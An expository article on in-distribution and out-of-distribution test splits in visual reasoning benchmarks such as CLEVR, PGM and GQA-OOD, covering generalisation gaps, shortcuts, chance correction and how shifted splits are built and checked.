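# In-distribution and out-of-distribution test splits in visual reasoning benchmarks

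## What the two kinds of test split are

Visual reasoning means answering questions about an image that require more than recognising the objects in it. A question may require counting, comparing, following a chain of spatial relations, or finding the rule behind a row of figures. Researchers measure how well machine-learning models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images and questions with known answers. Many benchmarks score a trained model separately on two test splits. The in-distribution (ID) split contains new items of the same kind as the training data, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) split contains items that differ from the training data in a way the designers chose. A model that scores well on the ID split and badly on the OOD split has probably learned a rule that works only on data like its training set.

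The first of two recurring example tasks is answering a question about a scene. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) has 100,000 computer-rendered pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours, with about a million questions. One question is about the size of the cylinder to the left of the brown metal object that is left of the big sphere. To answer it properly, a model has to find the sphere, then the metal object, then the cylinder, and then report the cylinder's size.

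The second task is a puzzle modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human IQ test from 1936. The model receives a three-by-three grid of small drawings with the last one missing, and must choose which of eight candidates completes it. In one puzzle from *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018), the number of shapes changes by a fixed step down each column. In another, the third drawing in each row has a shape wherever exactly one of the first two drawings has one.

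The final answer to such an item is its label. The intermediate facts about the image from which the label follows, such as the colour of an object or the number of shapes in a panel, are its concepts. A model can get the label right and the concepts wrong. Rim, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-IQ*, asked models for the total number of blocks in a stack and separately for simpler things like the number of columns and layers. The best models often gave the right total while failing the simpler questions. (Where a task's own rules let a model reach right labels from wrong concepts, researchers speak of a reasoning shortcut.)

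### Training, validation and test sets

Benchmark designers usually divide their items into training, validation and test sets. Developers fit the model's parameters to the training set and use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate or the size of the network. They do not use the test set until the end. *CLEVR* has 70,000 training images, 15,000 validation images and 15,000 test images. Johnson and colleagues tuned every model on the validation set and ran each finished model on the test set once.

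The standard theory assumes that all these items are independent draws from one distribution. Most dataset makers satisfy this assumption by assigning items to the sets at random. Test items are then "unseen" only in a weak sense. More than 17,000 of the roughly 150,000 *CLEVR* test questions also appear in the training set, but with different images. In Barrett and colleagues' puzzle set, the "neutral" test puzzles differ from the training puzzles in their pixels but use the same rules.

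Random assignment also means that a dataset's accidental regularities appear in both the training set and the test set. Teney and colleagues (2020) make this point central to their case for OOD tests in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the training photographs, they nearly always do in the test photographs too, so a model that only detects grass can appear to recognise cows.

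### The generalisation gap

Write $x$ for an input (an image with its question), $y$ for the correct label and $f$ for a trained model. Let $s(f(x),y)$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $p_{\text{train}}$ as the distribution behind the training data and $p_{\text{test}}$ as a different one, the two scores are

$$S_{\text{ID}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{train}}}[s(f(x),y)],\qquad S_{\text{OOD}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{test}}}[s(f(x),y)],$$

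and the generalisation gap is $G=S_{\text{ID}}-S_{\text{OOD}}$. In practice each expectation is an average over a few hundred or a few thousand fresh items.

This definition has two implicit conditions. First, the task must stay meaningful under $p_{\text{test}}$. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, specify that some image features must occur in both distributions and have the same relation to the label in both, or a model has nothing to carry over. Second, $f$ must be the same model in both scores. Teney and colleagues criticise the practice of retraining a method on a second, more balanced dataset to obtain its ID score, because this compares two different models.

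A benchmark may contain several regimes, each of which pairs a training set with a test set and keeps something particular out of training. *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) describes the puzzle set by Barrett and colleagues as having eight regimes, seven of which have a validation set that follows the training distribution and a test set that does not. In those seven, the validation score can stand in for the ID score, with the small reservation that developers have already used it to pick their settings.

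A single model can also have several gaps between its in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, trained a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) to find a path across a grid without stepping into a lake. The 1,000 training maps ranged from 3×3 to 6×6 cells. When the model saw each map as an image and wrote out its reasoning in words, it solved 80% of new maps in those sizes and 29% of maps from 7×7 to 10×10. On some of the larger maps, the start and goal are close enough together to fit in a small map. On larger maps where they are at least six rows or columns apart, farther than in any training map, the model solved 3%. The gap is therefore 51 or 77 points, depending on which set of larger maps is used for the test.

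A high ID score also doesn't guarantee a small gap between ID and OOD scores. On the same mazes, Neuhaus and colleagues compared LatentUM, which plans from the map image, with a model that reads the map as text coordinates and imitates a search algorithm. LatentUM scored 99% on the ID split and 27% on the larger maps, while the text-based model scored 98% and 89%.

### A toy example

Suppose the task is to name the shape in a picture, and in training every square is red and every circle is blue. A model could fit this training set perfectly by identifying the shape, or by answering "square" for red and "circle" for blue. Pictures in which the shapes have other colours can distinguish these two rules, whereas both rules give the same answers on new pictures from the same distribution.

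| Rule the model has learned | Colours as in training (ID) | Colours swapped (OOD) | Colours at random (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Read the colour | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The size of the gap depends on the test set as well as the model. When the colours are swapped, the model that uses shape has no gap, and the model that uses colour has a gap of 100 points. If the designers instead give each shape a random colour, the gap for the model that uses colour is 50 points, because its rule is right half the time by chance.

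The colour rule is a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives right answers on data like the training set but is not the rule the task is meant to test. Nothing in the training data shows that it is wrong, and if the designers had wanted the colour named, reading shape would have been the shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with a real network. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have separated the two classes. A simple three-layer network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the old layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the class. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies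 the same filters all over the image, could not have learned this shortcut.

Chance can also play a part. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce two different models, which may have learned different rules, and each model has its own gap. Małkiński and Mańdziuk therefore report a mean and a standard deviation over three seeds.

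*CLEVR* includes a real version of the coloured-shapes example. Johnson and colleagues made one set of scenes in which every cube was gray, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan, and a second set in which cubes and cylinders swapped palettes. Spheres could be any of the eight colours in both sets, so they served as a control. The best model, trained only on the first set, named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time on new scenes from that set and 51% of the time on scenes from the second. Its accuracy on spheres hardly changed. The model evidently relied partly on the link it had learned between shape and colour, but it still used the visible colour on many items, since a model that chose only from the palette it had learned for each shape would have scored 0% after the swap.

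Better models narrowed the gap but did not close it. The network in *Transparency by Design* (2018) answered 98.8% of all questions correctly on the first set and 75.4% on the second. It had the opposite weakness, since it could identify colours on any shape but recognised shapes reliably only in the colours they had in training.

### Three kinds of shift

A difference between $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ is called a distribution shift. The literature uses several overlapping sets of terms for these shifts, but most cases in visual reasoning fall into one of three categories.

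Sometimes the test inputs look new but the rule for answering them is the same as in training. In the toy example, this would be a test set of green squares and green circles. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the common name, covariate shift, and defines it as $p_{\text{train}}(x)\neq p_{\text{test}}(x)$ with $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) treats the case where some value of an attribute, such as the colour green, has zero probability in training and positive probability in the test. It also requires training to include at least two other values of the attribute, which is fair because a model that has only seen red has had no opportunity to learn that colour is irrelevant.

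A test set may also contain new classes or new combinations. If the new class is triangles, as in the toy task, a network that can only output "square" or "circle" cannot classify them correctly. The missing-panel puzzle avoids this problem because its answer is always one of eight pictures. New combinations are easier to arrange. Barrett and colleagues describe each puzzle by triples of a relation, an object type and an attribute, such as a progression in the colour of shapes. They kept seven of the 29 possible triples out of one training set, where every relation, object type and attribute still appeared in other triples, and put at least one of the seven into every test puzzle.

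In the third kind of shift, a feature $a$ that is irrelevant to the task changes its correlation with the answer $y$, so $p_{\text{train}}(y\mid a)\neq p_{\text{test}}(y\mid a)$. Swapping the colours is the extreme case. Wiles and colleagues use a milder one, in which the test set contains all combinations of attributes equally often, so the correlation disappears.

Ye and colleagues offer a way to measure how much of a shift comes from new features and how much from changed correlations. Let $z$ be a feature irrelevant to the task, with probability $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in the test. For a feature with a finite number of values their two quantities become

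$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\sum_{z:\,p(z)q(z)=0}|p(z)-q(z)|,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\sum_{z:\,p(z)q(z)\neq 0}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|.$$

Both $D_{\text{div}}$ and $D_{\text{cor}}$ lie between 0 and 1. If $z$ is colour in the toy example, swapping the colours gives $D_{\text{div}}=0$ and $D_{\text{cor}}=1$, because red and blue are as common as before but each now goes with the other shape. Random colours give $D_{\text{div}}=0$ and $D_{\text{cor}}=½$, and an all-green test set gives $D_{\text{div}}=1$ and $D_{\text{cor}}=0$.

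The headings can overlap. A red circle is also a new combination, so the swapped test set belongs under two of them, as does the *CLEVR* palette trade. Designers can also combine shifts on purpose. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models on 168 pairs of training and test data and found that two shifts together usually hurt performance more than one. When one shift was much harder than the other, though, adding the easier one made little further difference.

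### Correcting for chance

Raw gaps from different tasks are not comparable if some tasks are easier to guess than others. The chance level $c$ is the expected score from guessing, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 12.5% for a question with eight choices. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, explains that scores need correcting for chance because a score of 0.5 is better than guessing when chance is ¼ but not when it is ½.

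The usual remedy is the chance-corrected score

$$\tilde S=\frac{S-c}{1-c}.$$

If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the items and guesses on the rest, its expected score is $S=k+(1-k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives the formula. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that only guesses gets about 0. The colour-reader in the toy example gets −1 on the swapped set, which is so far below 0 that it suggests a systematic error rather than guessing. *SITE* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, applies the same idea to questions with varying numbers of options by adding up each question's chance level. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) adopts the measure to compare results across benchmarks.

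If both splits have the same chance level $c$, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by $1-c$. A raw gap of 20 points therefore becomes 0.40 on yes-or-no questions and about 0.23 on eight-choice puzzles. In the *CLEVR* palette trade, Johnson and colleagues also asked for the material of cubes and cylinders, and the best model's accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. The raw gap is 9 points for material and 34 for colour. Material has only two possible answers and colour has eight, so the corrected gaps are 0.18 and 0.39. After correction, the colour gap is about twice the material gap, rather than nearly four times.

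The correction assumes that a guesser picks uniformly at random among the options, but a trained model can guess better than that. Counting questions in *CLEVR* have eleven possible answers, from zero to ten, so uniform guessing would score about 9%. Always giving the most frequent training answer scored 35%, and a network given only the question, without the image, scored 42%. For such items, the score of a blind baseline like these is a better value for $c$ than 1 divided by the number of options.

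### Where the practice came from

The problem of passing a test without the ability it is meant to measure arose in psychology before it arose in computer science. *CLEVR* is named after Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in wall colour, but could no longer do so when the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. That control was in effect an OOD test. Barrett and colleagues point out a related weakness in human IQ tests, which is that people who practise too much learn tricks specific to the test.

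An early deliberate OOD split in visual reasoning, from 2016, swapped colour palettes between training and testing. The puzzle regimes of 2018 extended the idea to a systematic set of train-test pairings. In 2020, Teney and colleagues described OOD testing as increasingly popular, in a paper mostly about its misuse. The practice is now routine, though its names vary slightly. *VBVR-Pro* (2026), which compares more than 30 image- and video-generating models, reports "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" scores side by side. Its out-of-domain items come from entirely different tasks, so they differ from the training data much more than items with changed colours do.

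## How the out-of-distribution split is built

To build an OOD split, a designer changes something between training and test and tries to keep everything else the same. With photographs, the designer can withhold some material from training or select the unusual items in an existing test set. With computer-generated images, the designer can change a single property directly. Several standard examples date from 2020 to 2022. The models researchers tested then are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are now useful mainly for understanding the splits.

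### Holding out objects or pairings

Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, collected 10,972 items, each pairing a photograph with a caption such as "The cow is ahead of the person." The model has to judge whether the caption is true. They split the items once at random and once by object category. For the category split, they randomly assigned each category (cow, person, bench and so on) to training, validation or test. A model trained on captions about cows and benches might then be tested on captions about dogs and laptops, with the same kinds of spatial relation. Captions that link a training object to a test object fit in neither set, so Liu and colleagues discarded them, losing about half of the data.

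| | Random split | No shared objects |
|---|---|---|
| Training items | 7,680 | 4,713 |
| Validation items | 1,097 | 231 |
| Test items | 2,195 | 616 |
| LXMERT | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| ViLT | 69.3% | 63.0% |
| CLIP (not trained on the dataset) | 56.0% | 54.5% |

LXMERT, a vision-language model from 2019, scores 8.9 points lower on the split with new objects. This looks like a generalisation gap, but the two scores come from two different models. Let $f_R$ be LXMERT trained on the random split and $f_Z$ be LXMERT trained on the other one. Then

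$$S_{\text{random}}(f_R)-S_{\text{new}}(f_Z)=\big[S_{\text{random}}(f_R)-S_{\text{familiar}}(f_Z)\big]+\big[S_{\text{familiar}}(f_Z)-S_{\text{new}}(f_Z)\big],$$

where "familiar" means fresh captions about the objects in $f_Z$'s own training group. Only the last bracket is a generalisation gap. The one before it covers everything else that differs: $f_Z$ had 39% fewer training items, its developers chose the final version on 231 validation items instead of 1,097, and the test captions are not the same. Nobody can separate the two brackets from the published scores, because the dataset has no test set of familiar objects for $f_Z$.

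Liu and colleagues argue that training-set size is not the main cause. They retrained the models on growing portions of each training set, and on the split with new objects, most models stopped improving at about three quarters of the data. A few thousand more captions about the same objects therefore probably would not have closed the gap. This experiment doesn't measure the gap, but setting aside a few hundred of the 4,713 training items as an ID test would have measured it directly. Both CLIP scores come from the same unchanged model, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether the test sets differ in difficulty. The scores differ by 1.5 points, which is less than the sampling error of a 616-item test, but they are so close to the 50% chance level that they would barely change even if one set were harder.

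When everything in a caption is new, a low score doesn't show which new element caused it. Bongard-HOI, a dataset of photographs of people doing things with objects, has four test sets that cross a familiar or new object with a familiar or new action. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) reports no significant drop on any of them. For example, one tuned version of the model Phi scored 60.5% with both familiar, 59.0% with a new action, 52.5% with a new object and 62.0% with both new. Each score has a margin of error of about ±7 points, consistent with about 200 test items, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate drop.

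A milder method keeps every object and description in training and withholds only certain pairings of them, much as puzzle designers withhold combinations of rules and attributes. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) applied this method to a real robot arm that follows spoken-style instructions on a tabletop. In training, the model receives instructions about an upside-down striped cup, as well as demonstrations in which the arm moves an upside-down white cup but the cup is described only as "a white cup". In the OOD test, an upright and an upside-down white cup stand on the table, and the instruction is to move the upside-down one. Only the combination of object, description and movement in a spatial instruction is new.

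Three models completed both tests. Their average success rates fell from 73.3% to 52.0%, from 68.3% to 40.7%, and from 67.5% to 44.3%, but results differed greatly between tasks. When told to leave a certain number of objects in a bowl, all three failed every one of their 50 OOD attempts, nearly always because the arm did not move.

### Selecting rare answers

Withholding material leaves less data for training and requires a new training run. In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) left the training set unchanged and reorganised only the validation and test questions. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, is built from GQA, a large collection of photographs with automatically generated questions. GQA already groups questions of the same type about the same thing, such as the colour of a rose.

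For each group, Kervadec and colleagues measured how evenly the answers are spread, using the normalised entropy

$$\bar e=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\log p_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of possible answers and $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common and approaches 0 as one answer takes over. They kept the groups below 0.9. Within each of these, they called an answer rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the group's average answer.

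Suppose that 100 questions ask for the colour of a rose, and the answer is red for 70 of them, white for 20 and yellow for 10. The normalised entropy is 0.73, so the group stays. Each answer occurs 33 times on average, which puts the limit at 40. White and yellow are therefore rare answers, and red is a frequent one.

The resulting test set has 1,733 questions with frequent answers and 1,063 with rare ones. Each model is trained on the ordinary GQA training set and then evaluated on the whole test set, so all its scores come from the same trained model.

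| Model | All questions | Frequent answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 30.7% | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| BUTD | 46.4% | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| LXMERT | 54.6% | 57.7% | 49.8% |

The size of LXMERT's gap depends on which score represents ID performance. Kervadec and colleagues use the score on all questions, which gives a gap of 4.8 points, but that set includes the rare answers. Using the score on frequent answers instead gives 7.9 points. Using the score on the complete GQA test, 59.6%, gives 9.8 points, but that test also contains the evenly spread groups that they removed.

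A comparison of two BUTD models also tested whether the rare-answer score responds to a known bias. One was trained on GQA's balanced training set and the other on the raw version, in which common answers dominate more strongly. The models differed by only 0.9 points in overall accuracy, but by 3.5 points on rare answers and 6.3 points on the very rarest.

One weakness of this method is that a rare answer usually has few training examples too. A model may get it wrong because it has learned to prefer the common answer, or simply because it has had too little data to recognise the rare thing. A further experiment bears on this. Kervadec and colleagues gave one model the true list of objects in each image, so that it did not have to detect them. Its accuracy stayed almost level as the answers became rarer, while the other models ended up about 30 points below their overall accuracy. The questions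 with rare answers are therefore not harder to reason about once the objects are known, and much of the loss must involve recognising what is in the picture. (VQA-VS, a later benchmark, extends this kind of selection to several shortcuts.)

### Changing one factor at a time

In photographs, rare objects tend to come with unusual backgrounds, sizes and wording, so several things change at once. A generator avoids this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Super-CLEVR*, replaced the cubes and spheres of *CLEVR* with 21 models of vehicles and varied four factors separately:

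- Visual complexity is the amount of detail on the vehicles, such as a door of another colour or a striped texture. The scene layouts and questions are the same at all three levels.
- Question redundancy is the amount of unnecessary description, as in "the large bus behind the cyan car" when there is only one bus.
- Concept distribution is how often each shape, colour and material occurs. In the most uneven version, each is half as common as the one before it. Li and colleagues kept the distribution of sizes fixed, because small vehicles are harder to recognise.
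- Concept compositionality is which colours go with which shapes.

For each factor, a model was trained on each version and tested on the others. The relative loss, $(a-b)/a$, summarises the results, where $a$ is accuracy on the version used for training and $b$ is accuracy on a different one. The calculation for concept distribution differs slightly. FiLM and mDETR process the image and question together in a network. NSCL and NSVQA turn the question into a series of steps and carry them out on the objects they detect.

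| Model | Visual complexity | Question redundancy | Concept distribution | Concept compositionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 4.0% | 21.3% | 28.5% | 9.0% |
| mDETR | 9.8% | 19.1% | 36.3% | 9.5% |
| NSCL | 15.6% | 0.9% | 37.4% | 15.4% |
| NSVQA | 17.5% | 1.7% | 20.9% | 11.4% |

The step-by-step models lose almost no accuracy when questions contain extra words, but they lose more when the vehicles become more detailed. This difference would have been harder to see in a test that changed images and questions together. FiLM loses little accuracy as visual complexity increases, but it has less to lose because it answers only 60% of questions correctly even on the easiest images.

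The drop in accuracy also depends on the direction of the shift. When mDETR was trained on the most redundant questions, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 66.3% on questions with no redundancy. When it was trained on questions with no redundancy, its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 78.5% on the most redundant ones. The first drop is more than four times as large as the second, so averaging them would obscure the difference.

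*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for a task in which the model must draw the result of moving, rotating or otherwise changing coloured shapes on a grid. Each model trains on 100,000 examples and is tested on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD examples. The score of a transformer adapted to grids fell from 99.3% on the ID test to 90.1% on the OOD test when the OOD test had more objects than training. It fell from 98.0% to 77.0% with larger grids, from 85.0% to 26.6% with larger objects, from 86.9% to 19.0% with more complex objects, and from 95.0% to 0.2% with all four changes together. The single-factor results show that larger or more complex objects lower the score far more than additional objects do, which the combined result alone could not have shown.

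If a generator places objects at random and writes the question afterwards, the test scenes may differ from the training scenes only in ways that don't affect the answer. *TRAVLR* (Chow, Tan and Kan, 2021) therefore builds each scene around the property that determines the answer. For captions like "The red circle is to the right of the blue square", it reserves certain pairs of columns for the OOD test. A model that has memorised which column pairs go with "right" will fail this test, but one that compares the two positions will not. For counting, *TRAVLR* reserves pairs of a number and a shape, so three circles might appear only in the OOD test, while two circles and three triangles appear in training.

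Each model was scored by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "true" and "false" (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall). LXMERT, given only images, scored 99.8 on the ID test of spatial relations and 99.5 on the OOD test, so it had evidently not just memorised columns. For comparing quantities, the two numbers of objects were close together in training and further apart in the OOD test. UNITER, another vision-language model, fell from 85.2 on the ID test to 63.1 on the OOD test. The models generally made more errors on close numbers, so the OOD items should if anything have been easier, which makes it hard to attribute the drop to difficulty.

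### The four-way layout

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, divided each of three question-answering datasets into Train, Dev, Test-ID and Test-OOD. They grouped the questions by their first few words and randomly sent 80% of each group to one side (ID or OOD) and 20% to the other. The ID side might therefore receive 80% of one type of question but only 20% of another. They then divided the ID side into Train, Dev and Test-ID. For one dataset based on *CLEVR*, the four parts have about 83,000, 14,000, 21,000 and 22,000 questions.

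Developers use Train and Dev as usual, then run the finished model on both test sets. Both scores therefore come from the same training data, settings and training seed, which removes the ambiguity in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The ID score also shows whether the model learned the task at all. Tien-Smith and colleagues did not run the OOD split on two further robot models, which succeeded in only 21% and 0% of ID attempts, because failure on it would not have shown that new pairings were the problem.

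Readers also need both scores to interpret a smaller gap. On the *CLEVR*-based dataset, Ying and colleagues' training method, which uses information about the important parts of each image, raised the ID score from 71.4% to 72.8% and the OOD score from 36.8% to 43.8%, so the gap shrank because the OOD score improved. When Kervadec and colleagues added a method called BP to BUTD to make it rely less on patterns in the questions, the gap between frequent and rare answers also shrank, from 7.0 to 3.7 points, but accuracy fell from 49.1% to 34.5% on frequent answers and from 42.1% to 30.8% on rare ones.

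Designers disagree about whether the Dev set should have the same kind of shift as the test set. Ying and colleagues draw theirs from the ID side, so developers learn nothing about the shift before the final test. GQA-OOD has a shifted Dev set, partly because an older dataset, VQA-CP, had no Dev set and many developers tuned on its test questions. A shifted Dev set is certainly better than tuning on test questions, but it lets developers choose settings that suit the shift, so the final score measures performance under a shift they could prepare for.

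### Checks on a finished split

Duplicates are the simplest problem to look for. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) handles them in a sensible order for text puzzles. It removes repeated questions before dividing the rest into training and ID test sets, generates the harder OOD items with a different random seed, and checks the sets of new task types against the training data. Images need a further check, because two items can share a picture without sharing a question. Liu and colleagues' random split assigned captions rather than photographs, and their 10,972 captions describe only 6,940 photographs. Some photographs almost certainly occur in both the training and test sets of that split, which could raise the ID score.

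Equal difficulty is harder to establish, since a shift often makes the items more demanding as well as less familiar. One solution is to train a second model on the shifted version. In *Super-CLEVR*, NSVQA trained on the simplest images scored 95.2% on new images of that kind and 73.1% on the most detailed ones. When trained on the most detailed images, it scored 92.7% on them. Of the original 22.1-point drop, then, only about 2.5 points come from the detailed images being harder, and the other 19.6 come from the mismatch between training and test.

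*COGITAO* counts an answer as correct only if every cell of the grid is right, which is harder on a larger grid. The smallest training grids have 100 cells and the largest test grids have 400. If errors in different cells were independent, a model that got 98% of 100-cell grids right would get $0.98^4$, or 92%, of 400-cell grids right. The grid transformer got 77%, so the scoring rule probably accounts for less than half of its drop in accuracy.

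As a matched control, Tien-Smith and colleagues repeated 120 of the OOD robot scenes with an instruction that named the target directly. The arm had to make the same movement, but the model did not have to work out a spatial description. Success rose from 60.8% to 89.2% for the best model, and by 38 and 40 percentage points for the other two, so the arm could evidently perform most of the movements. They did not repeat the ID scenes this way, so the control does not show that the ID and OOD scenes were equally hard to act on.

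A builder should also compare how answers are distributed in the two test sets, because a difference changes how well a model can score by guessing. Chow and colleagues' OOD test of spatial relations has 9,918 true and 10,082 false captions, so a model that always gives the same answer gets about half of them right. GQA-OOD is uneven by design, and its question-only network scores 34.8% on frequent answers and 24.0% on rare ones. If LXMERT's scores are corrected for guessing, using these figures as the chance levels, they become 0.35 on frequent answers and 0.34 on rare ones, and its original 7.9-point gap almost disappears. That fits a model that finds the answer in the image about a third of the time and otherwise guesses from the question. Such a model still relies on guessing, but it does not seem to be any worse at using the image when the answer is rare.

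Finally, people should still be able to solve the shifted items. Liu and colleagues measured human accuracy at 95.4%, but only on 500 items from the random test set. The items with new objects had passed the same review by at least three people, so they are probably about as clear, though it would have been better to measure human accuracy on them separately.

People can succeed on a test even when the training data doesn't contain enough for a model to learn the answer. On captions with relations such as "near" and "far from", the models' accuracy fell from close to 75% to chance when the objects were new. Liu and colleagues suggest that what counts as near depends on the object, since being near an oven is different from being near a train. People know this from experience, but a model may have no way to learn it from captions about other objects. A similar problem could arise in *COGITAO*'s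 test of complex objects, where all the training objects are symmetric. Reflecting such an object across its axis of symmetry leaves its shape unchanged, so the training examples for a reflection task may not show what a reflection does.

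## Gaps on pattern-completion puzzles

Scene generators like the one behind *Super-CLEVR* let a designer control which objects appear in an image. In Raven-style puzzles, a model picks one of eight drawings to complete a three-by-three grid, and the designer can also control the grid's rules. The program that generates a puzzle sets its rules before drawing the panels, so the designer can keep a specific rule out of training and put it in every test puzzle.

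### Specifying a puzzle

The puzzle set by Barrett and colleagues has the name PGM, short for Procedurally Generated Matrices. Each puzzle begins as a set of one to four triples $(r,o,a)$, where $r$ is a relation, $o$ a type of object and $a$ an attribute. There are five relations: progression, XOR, OR, AND and "consistent union", in which the three panels share a common set of values in any order. The objects are shapes or lines, and the attributes are size, type, colour, position and number. That would give 50 triples, but only 29 can occur, 20 for shapes and nine for lines. (Lines vary only in colour and type.)

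The triple (progression, shape, colour), for example, means that the grey shade of the shapes changes steadily in one direction along the rows or columns. The generator picks the triples and values that obey them, fills in the other attributes and draws the result. In the harder version, which Barrett and colleagues used for their main results, the other attributes vary at random to distract the solver. Their network, WReN, scored 62.6% with these distractions and 78.3% without them.

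### PGM's eight regimes

Each regime has its own 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. The validation score serves as the ID score, and the gap is the validation score minus the test score. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, an earlier survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), lists both scores for SCL, a small network from 2020.

| Regime | What training leaves out | Validation | Test | Gap (points) |
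|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 87.6% | 87.1% | 0.5 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 4 of 20 pairs of attributes | 88.6% | 79.6% | 9.0 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 40 of 400 pairs of triples | 88.7% | 76.6% | 12.1 |
| Interpolation | Every second value of colour and size | 97.9% | 56.0% | 41.9 |
| Held-out triples | 7 of 29 triples | 88.1% | 23.0% | 65.1 |
| Held-out line-type | Every triple about the type of lines | 87.9% | 14.1% | 73.8 |
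| Extrapolation | The upper half of colour and size values | 99.1% | 19.8% | 79.3 |
| Held-out shape-colour | Every triple about the colour of shapes | 98.3% | 12.6% | 85.7 |

In the two "pairs" regimes, both rules of a test puzzle appear in training, but never in the same puzzle. SCL does fairly well there. It does far worse when a single triple is new, even though the relation, object and attribute all appear in other training triples. On the colour of shapes it scores no better than chance (12.5%), so nothing it learned in training carries over.

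Each regime requires a separate training run, so these gaps come from eight trained models with the same design. Each gap should be measured from that model's own ID score. Using the neutral score instead would make the interpolation gap 31 points rather than 42. The interpolation training puzzles are easier because colour and size have only half as many values, and Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores across regimes for this kind of reason.

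The shape-colour result probably reflects both a lack of practice and a learned tendency to ignore shape colour. Attributes without a rule vary at random, so the training puzzles in this regime show shapes in many colours that never affect the answer. A model that ignores these colours loses nothing in training and may even do better. In the test, shape colour does matter, and since a PGM puzzle has only 1.37 rules on average, there is often no other rule to use. Barrett and colleagues argue that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. That seems right, but the person, unlike the model, would not first have seen a million puzzles in which shape colour was random.

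### The 2025 results and their average

In 2025 Małkiński and Mańdziuk compared their new network, PoNG, with six others on all eight regimes. The table below shows four of the seven networks. DRNet combines two separate image encoders, Slot-Abstractor divides each panel into objects before comparing them, and MRNet processes the panels at three resolutions. The last row is a recalculation without the neutral regime.

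| Test accuracy | DRNet | PoNG | Slot-Abstractor | MRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (ID) | 99.1% | 98.1% | 91.5% | 93.4% |
| Interpolation | 83.8% | 75.2% | 91.6% | 68.1% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 93.7% | 92.1% | 63.3% | 38.4% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 78.1% | 97.7% | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| Held-out triples | 48.8% | 46.1% | 20.4% | 25.9% |
| Held-out line-type | 27.9% | 16.9% | 16.7% | 30.1% |
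| Held-out shape-colour | 13.1% | 12.6% | 14.3% | 16.9% |
| Extrapolation | 22.2% | 19.9% | 39.3% | 19.2% |
| Published average (all eight) | 58.3% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 43.4% |
| Average of the seven OOD regimes | 52.5% | 51.5% | 46.3% | 36.3% |

PoNG loses almost nothing on new pairs of triples and about half its accuracy on new triples, and it falls to chance on the colour of shapes. No single number could stand for its generalisation gap. (The table has no validation scores, so the exact gaps are unknown.)

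The published average is flawed because it counts the ID regime as one of eight tests of generalisation. Leaving that regime out lowers the seven models' averages by 5.6 to 7.1 points but doesn't change their order, and DRNet stays one point ahead of PoNG.

The choice of OOD regimes matters more. DRNet beats PoNG in six of the seven regimes, mostly by small margins, and PoNG wins the seventh by 19.6 points. Without the line-type regime, in which both models do badly, PoNG would lead by 57.3% to 56.6% on the remaining OOD tests. DRNet's one-point lead across all seven depends on that single regime, so it is not a good reason to prefer DRNet.

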